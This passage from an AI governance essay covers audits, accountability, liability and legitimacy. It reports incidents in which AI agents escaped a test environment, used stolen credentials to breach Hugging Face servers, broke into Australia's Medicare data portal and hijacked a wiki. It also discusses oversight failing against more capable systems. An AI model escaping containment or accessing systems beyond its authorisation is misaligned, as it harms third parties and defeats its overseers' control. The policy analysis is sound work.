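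On paper, the draft comes closer than the state laws to meeting all three conditions. The evaluators would not depend on the developer for fees, they could watch decisions as staff made them, and the government could act on what they found. The evaluators might still grow sympathetic to people they worked beside for years, so the regulator would probably have to rotate them.

A mandatory evaluation can have little effect if the evaluator has no power to block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this criticism of another proposed framework, which would require a US government body to evaluate models before release. The evaluator could not stop a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed evaluator could therefore have almost no influence.

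### OpenAI, METR and the dismissed researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

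*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give details. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers fear that the company's communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety.

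It is unclear from these accounts who is right. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR, and sharing a particular document could still have breached policy. Either way, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs after contact with an evaluator may become more guarded in interviews, which are one of the few ways to learn how a company makes decisions in practice. A written agreement before the investigation on what staff could share would have protected both sides. Illinois's law includes whistleblower protections for developers' employees, while those in AB 1405 cover the auditor's employees.

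METR also depended on OpenAI for resources. Its investigation used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The model it used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An investigator who needs a company's free credits may find it harder to start an investigation the company does not want, though none of this shows that METR's findings were wrong.

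### Objections to external audits

Developers worry that auditors who work for several rivals will pass on trade secrets. Companies considering a merger face a similar problem and give confidential files to a "clean team", whose members take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict. Illinois allows developers to restrict note-taking and copying and to require auditors to read documents on site. If these restrictions are too tight, auditors may be unable to show later what a finding was based on.

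Giving auditors access also creates a security risk, since anyone who breaks into the auditor's systems may reach the developer's models. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure environments where auditors can run tests without taking anything away. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Auditors can reduce the risk by asking only for the access they need to check a claim. Checking whether caseworkers approved every suspension, for example, does not require access to the model's weights.

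Expertise is scarce too. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised the concern that the industry is still developing and audits are costly, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405. Cost is a weak objection for the companies that Illinois covers, because a $1 million audit is at most 0.2% of their revenue. The shortage of people is more serious, because many of those who understand frontier models work for the developers, and strict rules on past employment could exclude some of the best candidates. Brundage and colleagues would let lead auditors hire specialists for particular questions, but this helps only if there are enough independent specialists.

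Finally, audits may reassure people more than the evidence justifies. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", in which the public believes a clean audit rules out fraud. In Illinois, a developer could write a weak safety framework, follow it, and receive a good report. California's SB 813 partly guards against this by making an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm. Audit reports could also state their level of assurance and what the auditors could not have detected. Otherwise, an official at the benefits agency who saw "independently audited" in a supplier's brochure might assume somebody had checked how the system treats missing return flights, when the auditors had instead looked at the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

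## Institutions that must answer for what an agent does

An auditor's findings help the benefits claimant only if someone has to answer for them. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor must answer. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct, and the forum can question the actor and debate whether its reasons were good enough. The forum then passes judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

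For the benefits agency, the forum might be a parliamentary committee. The agency's chief executive would supply figures on suspensions, MPs would ask why nobody had noticed the missing airport, and the committee would publish its conclusions. Bovens counts both formal consequences, such as dismissal, and informal ones, such as bad publicity. These consequences only have to be possible, so a chief executive who explains the mistake well and keeps the job is still accountable.

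### Responsibility, liability and transparency

Causal responsibility concerns what brought about a result. The incomplete travel database helped cause the claimant's suspension, but nobody can question a database or penalise it. An AI agent can also cause harm, and it can produce text that looks like a justification. But it has no money or position to lose, so a person or organisation has to answer for what it does.

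Legal liability means that someone can be penalized or made to pay compensation. The agency might settle the claimant's lawsuit without explaining what went wrong. Conversely, a minister may have to answer to Parliament for a mistake that broke no law.

Transparency means that outsiders can see what an organisation does. Bovens regards it as useful to accountability but insufficient, because it does not require a forum that asks questions. An agency could publish its whole audit trail, with the names removed, and ignore every question about it. Even an agency that answered every question would lack legitimacy if it had no right to use the power it was asked about.

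### Knowledge and control along the supply chain

Regulators usually hold an organisation responsible for the activity it carries out. Reed and colleagues argue that agentic systems undermine the assumptions behind this practice: that the organisation knows the risks of its activity and can control them, that people make its decisions, and that those people can explain them. They cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who hold that accountability is coherent only if the responsible organisation has knowledge and control at the same time.

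In a benefits office, a manager can ask a caseworker why she stopped a payment, and retrain her if the reason was bad. With an agentic system, those abilities are split among parties in the supply chain, none of which has complete information. The agency can switch the system off, but it must rely on others to retrain the model.

Employers answer for their staff, but Reed and colleagues object to treating an agent as another employee because it is less predictable than a person. It may confuse correlation with causation, or take risks that its user would not, and the user cannot easily detect either problem. It also cannot reliably explain its decisions, so a regulator who investigates one breach learns little about whether the same system will commit another.

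Firms also have a reason to limit monitoring, because thorough monitoring obliges them to intervene and creates evidence against them. If they monitor little, they can plausibly claim ignorance. Evidence gathered for one regulator may also reveal breaches of other regulators' rules. Reed and colleagues conclude that firms will prefer ignorance when they would learn of a problem too late to prevent it but early enough to be responsible for it. If the benefits agency checked 20 suspensions and found three wrong, it would have to review thousands more.

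Outsourcing a task does not necessarily transfer responsibility for it. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that an organisation can safely hand a task to an outside agent when the result is easy to check and a contract can shift responsibility for it. A supplier could extract travel dates from scanned boarding passes, since anyone can compare a date with the document. A decision to stop someone's income is hard to check, and responsibility for it is hard to transfer, so the agency would need to keep control of the evidence, the review and the final approval. Their argument is theoretical, and they illustrate it without testing it on real organisations.

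### Proposed remedies

#### Strict responsibility of the user

Lawmakers could make users responsible for whatever their systems do, even if no one could have foreseen it. A claimant would then know whom to approach, and an agency could not send her to its contractor. European data protection law comes close to this. An organisation that lets an agent decide how to process personal data has itself made a decision about processing, so Reed and colleagues see no basis for excusing it from responsibility for the results. They describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from minorities for suspected fraud. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected that defence.

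Strict responsibility makes users answer for faults they could neither find nor fix. It may also be weaker in practice than it looks, because regulators publish guidance, are often lenient with firms that follow it, and mostly ask for governance systems, which can reduce risks but not eliminate them. Reed and colleagues think the effective standard is close to due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of absolute responsibility. The benefits agency might meet that standard by following guidance that did not cover gaps in travel data.

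Where a law requires reasonable care, someone also has to decide how careful an AI system should be. Reed and colleagues suggest it should do at least as well as a person in the same situation, which would let experienced caseworkers assess it as they would a colleague. A UK law on self-driving vehicles uses a similar test, comparing them with careful and competent human drivers. The benefits system did badly by that standard, since a competent caseworker would probably have asked the claimant where she was before stopping her payments.

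#### Duties on developers and other suppliers

Regulators can influence suppliers through their customers' contracts. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms that outsource work to ensure that the supplier discloses problems, cooperates with the regulator and allows access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist such terms for agents, because the main risk is unpredictable behaviour.

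A government can also regulate suppliers directly. Since 2025 the UK Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. A designated supplier must submit annual self-assessments and take part in scenario tests. The major AI developers are likely candidates for designation once financial firms depend on their models.

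Many of these suppliers are foreign, which makes them harder to regulate. Their governments may object, and a developer could face contradictory duties in different countries. Financial regulators coordinate internationally, but those who regulate online content often disagree about what people may publish. Regulators would also need enough expertise to combine what users and suppliers tell them, and many people with that expertise work for AI companies. Even a cooperative developer could not have warned the benefits agency about an airport it knew nothing about. Reed and colleagues still favour regulating suppliers. Microsoft, which such duties might cover, helped to fund their work.

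#### Named senior managers

Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, financial firms assign responsibility for important areas to named executives. If a firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, a regulator can penalise the executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

This can extend to mistakes that involve suppliers. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly managed the supplier responsible for the move.

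This is difficult to apply to agents because an executive also needs knowledge and control. The Mills Review, a 2026 review for the FCA that Reed and colleagues cite, warns that regulators may be unable to identify who is responsible for an AI system's decision, or that the responsible person may lack meaningful control. It is also hard to say which steps are reasonable. In July 2026, the UK regulators that Reed and colleagues examined were still researching or consulting on guidance for autonomous AI.

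Naming a person is still better than naming nobody. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found in 2025 that many online services had not clearly identified who was responsible for assessing their risks. An executive at the benefits agency could also do things that a caseworker could not, such as delay the launch until the travel data were complete.

#### Registers of agents

A public register would list each agentic system, its purpose and the organisation that answers for it. If agents also carried identifiers, someone who found an unfamiliar agent on their servers could look up whom to call. The EU's AI Act will require public authorities to register their use of most high-risk systems.

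Registers work only if organisations fill them in. The UK government told its departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools, but the Guardian reported in November 2024 that none had registered an AI system since this became mandatory. Agents can also start sub-agents that exist for a few minutes, so registering whole systems would be more practical. An agent that broke into a server might not present its identifier. Even a complete register would supply only information, and some forum would still have to ask questions about its contents.

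### The moral crumple zone

When many people and organisations contribute to a failure, the nearest human often takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

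One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Elish argues that public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to how automation had left them with little practice for such a moment.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. US accident investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and inadequate supervision of its drivers, and found that its software did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been careless,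 but a company should expect lapses when it has one person watch a usually reliable machine for hours.

The caseworker at the benefits agency who approves the claimant's suspension could end up in the same position. The audit trail would record her name beside the decision, but perhaps not that her manager had given her 400 requests to review that day. An investigator should ask whether she had the time, information and authority to prevent the mistake. If she did not, whoever set her workload or chose the data should answer for the mistake. The audit trail could help by recording how much time each reviewer had and what they saw on the screen.

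People sometimes blame the machine when there is no operator they can easily blame. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, an expert quoted by Scimex (2026), a science news service, warned that saying "The AI went rogue" must not become a way to shift responsibility away from the institutions behind the AI.

### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI had another such incident in June 2026, when one of its agents broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

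OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into Medicare's statistics service and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

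| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
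| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 96 |

#### Who knew

It seems that nobody knew about the breach for up to 54 days. OpenAI found it during a review of billions of past runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. It then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. Its email went to a public address for reporting security problems, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The government caused the remaining delay. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

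OpenAI also decided which incidents to disclose. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company judged the Institute of Health and Welfare incident too minor to meet its disclosure criterion, because the access "seemed consistent with public access". That judgment may well have been right, but no one outside the company could check it before others made it public.

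In other cases, outsiders revealed the incident first. Hugging Face announced the July attack five days before OpenAI confirmed its role. OpenAI also did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki until after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan (2026).

#### Who could demand reasons

An Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He accepted that it should have told them sooner, even with partial information, and agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Kwon flew in from the US for the hearing, and the committee would probably have struggled to compel an executive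 abroad to attend.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet conducted the government's own investigation. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's initial disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government had designed its incident procedures for malicious attacks and was unprepared for an incident this unusual.

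The government had to answer questions too. Senator Fatima Payman requested its correspondence about the breach, and a minister released almost 100 pages in November. The documents confirmed the nine-day delay.

#### Who could impose consequences

Australia had no AI safety regulator that could penalise OpenAI. The government considered whether the breach had broken existing law, and several experts called for prosecution. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not directly answer in November when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

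The consequences up to then were mostly informal. Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", although he considered its direct effects minor. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and promised to work with the country on how developers should disclose such incidents. It also blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for other cases. These measures may do more good than a fine, but they were voluntary, and OpenAI could have done less.

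Australia's government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for breaking mandatory safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. That would give a foreign developer a reason to comply even if its own government objects.

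The review also proposed a "failure to prevent" offence, which a developer would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors could then focus on the developer's precautions and would have less need to show that anyone foresaw the particular act. Courts would still have to decide which precautions were reasonable, as they do for senior managers.

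### Reporting deadlines and other duties

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The EU's AI Act and Singapore's guidance deal more with the organisations that use AI.

| Law or framework | Starts | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents | 15 days |
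| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers and users manage risks, keep logs and ensure human oversight | Varies with the type of incident |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | January 2026, voluntary | Organisations limit agents' powers and assign responsibility for them | None |

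If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach within a set period starting on 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August, two weeks before the company's email. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before 12 August.

But it is not clear that either state's law would have applied. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, and New York modelled the final version of its law on California's. An agent reading unpublished health statistics probably does not meet that definition. Developers also send these reports to state officials, so Services Australia might not have heard about the breach even if OpenAI had reported it on time.

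The EU's high-risk duties would be more useful to the benefits claimant because they cover the agency that uses the system. Reed and colleagues point out that most of these duties require suitable processes without guaranteeing a result, and that a regulator can confirm the paperwork is complete without learning whether a system is safe. They regard the duty to suspend a system as an exception. A user with reason to think that its system may pose a risk must stop using it, so many letters from people who never emigrated could oblige the agency to act. The EU has postponed this duty for benefits systems until December 2027.

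Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote a framework specifically for agentic AI. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data before deployment, and to divide responsibility clearly among managers, technical staff, users and outside suppliers. It also recommends technical controls and training for the people who use agents. The framework is closer to what the benefits agency needs than a law about catastrophic risk is. But compliance is voluntary, so an organisation that ignores the framework faces no penalty under it.

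### The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills

Two bills in the US Congress would give a federal regulator more direct power over developers. According to Transformer's survey of AI bills, neither bill had become law by 4 December 2026. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Neither would override stronger state laws.

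Under Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the regulator could intervene against a dangerous model, but developers would have no general, binding federal safety standard to meet beforehand. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

Under the MONITOR Act, a model that an understaffed regulator had not yet examined would have to wait. Requiring approval before release would not by itself have prevented the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was using that agent internally.

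## What legitimacy means for a system that acts on people

Legitimacy concerns whether a company or agency had the right to use a power. It can lack that right even if it answers fully to a regulator for using the power. The word "legitimacy" has two senses, and an AI system can lack legitimacy in one sense but have it in the other.

### Belief and rightfulness

A power has sociological legitimacy when the people subject to it believe that its holder exercises it rightfully. The sociologist Max Weber held that every system of authority rests on such a belief, and that people in modern states mainly see officials as legitimate when they follow known rules. The political theorist David Beetham judged legitimacy by whether power follows rules, whether those rules are justified, and whether people consent. Tom Tyler, a psychologist, found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily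 when they have had a say, been treated neutrally and respectfully, and been given an explanation. The legal scholar Abiri (2026) draws on all three in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* to ask when people will accept the power of AI systems.

A power has normative legitimacy if it is actually rightful, whatever people believe about it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) hold in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that a power is legitimate if it meets the conditions that make it morally permissible among free and equal people. A survey could show whether claimants accept a benefits agency's power to suspend their payments, but not whether they should accept it.

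Either can exist without the other. Stone and Mittelstadt mention Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which the public regarded as upstanding companies until their misconduct came to light. The Post Office is a closer parallel to the benefits agency, since courts accepted its prosecutions of subpostmasters for years before recognising the injustice. The reverse happened in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957, when federal courts ordered a high school to admit nine Black students. Many white residents denied that the courts had any right to do this, though few people today would agree with them. President Eisenhower sent troops to enforce the order.

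Stone and Mittelstadt expect people to be wrong especially often about whether automated systems are rightful, because people stop questioning institutions they deal with every day, software looks objective, and companies often keep its workings secret. Stone and Mittelstadt still consider public belief worth studying, because a system that people reject may not survive, and campaigners can use that risk to force changes.

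### How legitimacy differs from related properties

An aligned AI system safely pursues the objectives people intend. Its legitimacy depends on who had the right to choose those objectives. Abiri gives the example of social media, which let far more people publish and organise but also provoked a long dispute about why a handful of companies should set the rules for speech.

Accuracy does not give a system the right to decide either. Stone and Mittelstadt ask the reader to imagine being much better with money than a friend who spends impulsively. You would manage her finances better than she does, but that does not entitle you to take them over.

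Legality is harder to separate from legitimacy because public bodies usually get their powers from statutes. But unjust regimes have statutes too, and legal form can make people accept a power without making it rightful. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which bare legality, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, led respondents in China to see even online censorship as more legitimate. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect.

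Trust is an expectation that someone will act well. The claimant might trust a retired caseworker next door more than she trusts the agency, but the neighbour has no right to suspend anyone's payments. She might also distrust a judge but accept the judge's right to decide her case. Accountability, in Bovens's sense, means that someone who holds a power has to answer to a forum for how they use it, whether or not they should have held it.

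### Lazar's three questions about power

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) is about computer systems that people use to exercise power over others by determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. The benefits agent is such a system. Lazar argues that this power is open to objection even when its holder uses it well, because it exposes people to a risk of wrongful interference, puts them in an unequal relationship with whoever holds it, and lets someone else set the terms on which they live together.

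Good results can outweigh these objections, but Lazar thinks they cannot remove them. A full justification has to answer three questions:

- What is the power for? It must serve justified ends.
- How does its holder use it? The holder must treat like cases alike, let people understand and contest decisions, and face review for misconduct.
- Who holds it? The holder must have the authority to do so, which for important institutions should come from the people they govern.

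During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities wanted phone apps to trace infected people's contacts. The apps could work well only with a Bluetooth protocol from Apple and Google, and the two companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. Lazar objects that two companies made this choice for everyone, when it belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries. He sets aside whether the design struck the right balance.

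How power is exercised and who exercises it matter most when the stakes are high and the power-holder governs people, meaning that it sets and enforces the rules they live under. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) allows an exception for grave and urgent threats, when unaccountable power may be the only way to prevent disaster. Outside such emergencies, the benefits of power are not enough to justify it if objections to how it is exercised or who exercises it could be met without undue difficulty.

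The same lecture describes Pre-Emptopolis, an imaginary online city where software makes every forbidden action impossible. Ordinary law has to be public because it relies on people knowing the rules and mostly choosing to follow them, which also lets people criticise the rules or openly disobey. The rulers of Pre-Emptopolis don't need to publish their rules or rely on anyone choosing to follow them. The benefits agent has some of the same power, because a suspension takes effect whether or not the claimant knows or accepts the rule. When caseworkers carried out suspensions by hand, the agency at least needed them to cooperate.

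#### Could a machine hold authority?

So far the power belongs to the people who use the system. Lazar argues that an AI system exercises power itself if it substantially affects people and its makers do not effectively control it. It seems to Lazar "extremely unlikely" that such a system could be a justified authority. People could not follow its reasoning or predict its behaviour well enough to be secure against wrongful interference, and a society that let it govern would no longer govern itself. Lazar concludes that researchers should aim to prevent such systems, however well aligned, instead of preparing to hand power to them.

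Voters might still choose to authorise such a system, as they accept central banks run by unelected experts. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) explains why the comparison may fail. Delegation to experts works because the legislature can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. Overseers might be unable to do any of this with a system far more capable than they are. The benefits agent does not raise this problem as long as officials can cap its suspensions, halt it and reverse what it did, because they then still hold the power and must justify it.

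### Abiri's three principles

Abiri is concerned with sociological legitimacy and proposes three principles for regulators who want people to be able to recognise AI-backed power as rightful.

Integration means making the important rules for an AI system through a process whose authority people already accept. For a public body, that would be legislation or formal rule-making. At the benefits agency, Parliament or a minister answerable to it would decide whether travel records may count as evidence of emigration, publish the reasons, and accept petitions to change the rule. In the original case, the rule might exist only in a contractor's instructions to the agent.

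Familiarity means explaining the rules in forms that people know how to use. Abiri recommends plain-language rulebooks with stable terms, notice of changes, and short statements of reasons. A claimant could then look up "travel abroad", learn that a missing return flight may stop her payment, and know to keep her boarding pass. Publishing more can reduce trust if the documents confuse people or do not match practice.

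Contestation, which Abiri calls "a credible second look", requires a simple way for people to challenge a decision, an impartial reviewer with access to the records, a published timetable, and a remedy if the decision was wrong. Repeated successful challenges should also change the rule. If ten claimants showed that they had come home through the same airport, the agency would have to stop relying on its travel data.

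Abiri makes a modest claim for these principles. Law "cannot manufacture trust", but it can create conditions in which people are more likely to recognise a power as rightful, though they may still refuse to do so. Legal forms can also become a performance. An organisation may set up a review board and publish policies but change little in practice, and if people notice, these efforts can make it look less legitimate.

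The problem is harder if people do not notice, because they may then accept a power that is not rightful. Abiri guards against this by requiring reviewers who can overturn decisions and public consultation that can change the rules. These conditions would do much to make the power rightful as well as accepted, but an agency could not learn from a measure of public acceptance whether it had met them.

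### Non-domination

*Digital Domination* (2025) quotes a stricter test of power from the philosopher Philip Pettit, by which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in certain of the other's choices, at will and with impunity. It need not interfere to dominate. A slave whose kindly master never gives orders is still unfree, because the master could start at any time.

A state constantly interferes with people, for instance by taxing them. Pettit accepts that it can do so without dominating them, as long as citizens share control over it equally and can contest what it does. He calls this kind of protection "antipower". A Universal Credit claimant who cannot formally challenge a suspension lacks an important part of that protection, even if the department treats her well.

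Lazar prefers not to rely on the idea of non-domination, because nobody can eliminate every possibility of arbitrary interference and trying to might be undesirable. Lazar also thinks the idea combines concerns about freedom, equality and self-government that are clearer when kept apart. For the benefits agency, the two approaches lead to much the same demands. Lazar would want strict procedures to make wrongful suspensions unlikely, and Pettit would want claimants to be able to force the agency to follow them.

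### An agent that never makes a mistake

Suppose the benefits agent suspends payments to every claimant who no longer qualifies and to no one else. But it got this power when an engineer at the contractor switched the function on during an update, and no parliament, minister or agency official approved it. The agent gives no reasons, so when a claimant asks why her money stopped, nobody can tell her.

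The system may have sociological legitimacy at first, because claimants may accept its decisions in the false belief that the agency approved it. Tyler's research suggests that many would object if they learned that it had not, including some who agreed that they had not qualified. The system also violates all three of Abiri's principles, because no recognised body made the rule, nobody can explain it and nobody can review how the system applies it.

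For Lazar, the agent serves a justified end but fails on procedure and authority. Stone and Mittelstadt would compare the contractor to someone who is good with money and takes over a friend's finances. On Pettit's account, the contractor dominates the claimants despite the agent's perfect record, because it could change the agent's rule at any time and they could not stop it.

Susienka, also a philosopher, raises an objection that official approval would not remove. When people such as judges and doctors hand high-stakes decisions to AI, they risk degrading the dignity of those affected, even if the AI always agrees with human experts, because respect for a person requires another person to bear the moral weight of the decision. If this applies to caseworkers too, the agency would owe claimants a human decision even when it could not improve the result.

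#### The reply from results

Someone who judges power by its results would say the claimants have lost nothing, because everyone who qualifies gets paid and payments stop only when they should. Authorised institutions have done far worse. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), the DWP's fraud detection system wrongly flagged around 200,000 legitimate claims. On this view, reasons and appeals are useful only because they catch mistakes, so a system that makes no mistakes does not need them.

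This reply assumes that people can know the agent is flawless. In practice they would have to compare its decisions with the facts, which requires reasons, records and appeals. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz came fairly close to judging authority by results. He held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. But as Rost notes, Raz's test applies only where people can independently assess the authority's performance, and the claimants cannot.

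The thought experiment also assumes that everyone agrees on what a mistake is. Even when a flight record is correct, people reasonably disagree about how long a claimant may spend abroad with a dying parent before she stops qualifying. Any system that acts on uncertain evidence must also trade off wrongful suspensions against missed overpayments. Someone has to make these choices before anyone can call the agent accurate, and it does not specify who has the right to make them.

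Suppose the claimants could verify the agent's record and everyone agreed on the rules. Stone and Mittelstadt might then agree with someone who looks only at results to leave the agent running. They accept that illegitimate power can be permissible on balance, and give the example of apartheid South Africa enforcing its law against murder. But they would still say the claimants had a complaint, whereas someone who looks only at results would call the missing approval a formality that changes nobody's payment. The two sides would still disagree about whether it wrongs people to be under the power of someone with no right to it. No test of the software could settle that disagreement, but it matters little for systems that do make mistakes, because both sides need reasons and appeals to find those mistakes.

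### Does a private company's agent need legitimacy?

Many private AI agents need no special justification. A supermarket can let an agent reorder milk, and Stone and Mittelstadt assume that companies may use software to exercise their existing legal powers, such as hiring staff. Some private decisions also need not be fair. For example, a girl may choose her birthday dinner without considering what her brother likes.

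The need arises when automation gives power to someone new or changes what a power-holder can do. Stone and Mittelstadt's example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over who stays in jail before trial, which had previously been a matter for the state. The benefits agency's contractor is in a similar position if its engineers decide how much evidence of emigration is enough. Paying the contractor to write software does not clearly authorise it to make that decision.

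A company can also acquire public power through its size. Meta, which owns Facebook, created an Oversight Board that reviews some of its decisions about what users may post. Abiri thinks such procedures can improve how a company uses its power but cannot justify its having so much power over public speech. Lazar makes the same criticism because the board's authority comes from Facebook's own decision to create it.

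Companies often rely on consent. Consent must be informed, and it must be voluntary, meaning that the person has a reasonable alternative. Someone who lets an agent book their travel can meet both conditions. But when a landlord uses an agent to screen tenants, the landlord has agreed to the supplier's terms, while an applicant may not know the agent exists. Even if she knows, she has no reasonable alternative if every landlord nearby uses one. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that poor and marginalised people have the fewest alternatives, so their agreement is the least likely to be voluntary. They conclude that consent can justify low-stakes systems at best.

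Power over the affected person therefore needs another justification. One candidate is public reason, John Rawls's idea that those in power must justify the basic rules of a society in terms that no reasonable person would reject. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that it can settle detailed questions, such as how many good tenants a screening agent may wrongly turn away. They are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over the rules. A legislature could decide what evidence landlords may use and require them to give rejected applicants a reason, without citizens having to vote on every product.

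### Rost's comparison of six arrangements

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares how well six existing arrangements meet standards drawn from political theory. Rost asked the same six questions about each arrangement and rated every answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. Legitimacy here means that the arrangement offers public justifications that people subject to it could reasonably accept. Non-domination means that those affected can effectively contest decisions. Rost uses "corrigibility" to mean outsiders' power to correct or halt a system, which resembles enforceable control. Subsidiarity means that decisions are made at the lowest level able to make them well.

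| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Non-domination | Accountability | Power to correct | Resilience | Subsidiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores in US criminal sentencing | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of medical devices that use AI | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Strained | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
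| International nuclear inspections, as a model for AI | Adequate | Strained | Strong | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| AI developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained |

Rost finds that legitimacy and non-domination are the most consistently strained, and suggests this is because both require people to understand what a system is doing, which gets harder as systems become more capable. A regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the system, so the power to correct it depends more on how well lawmakers design the institution than on such understanding.

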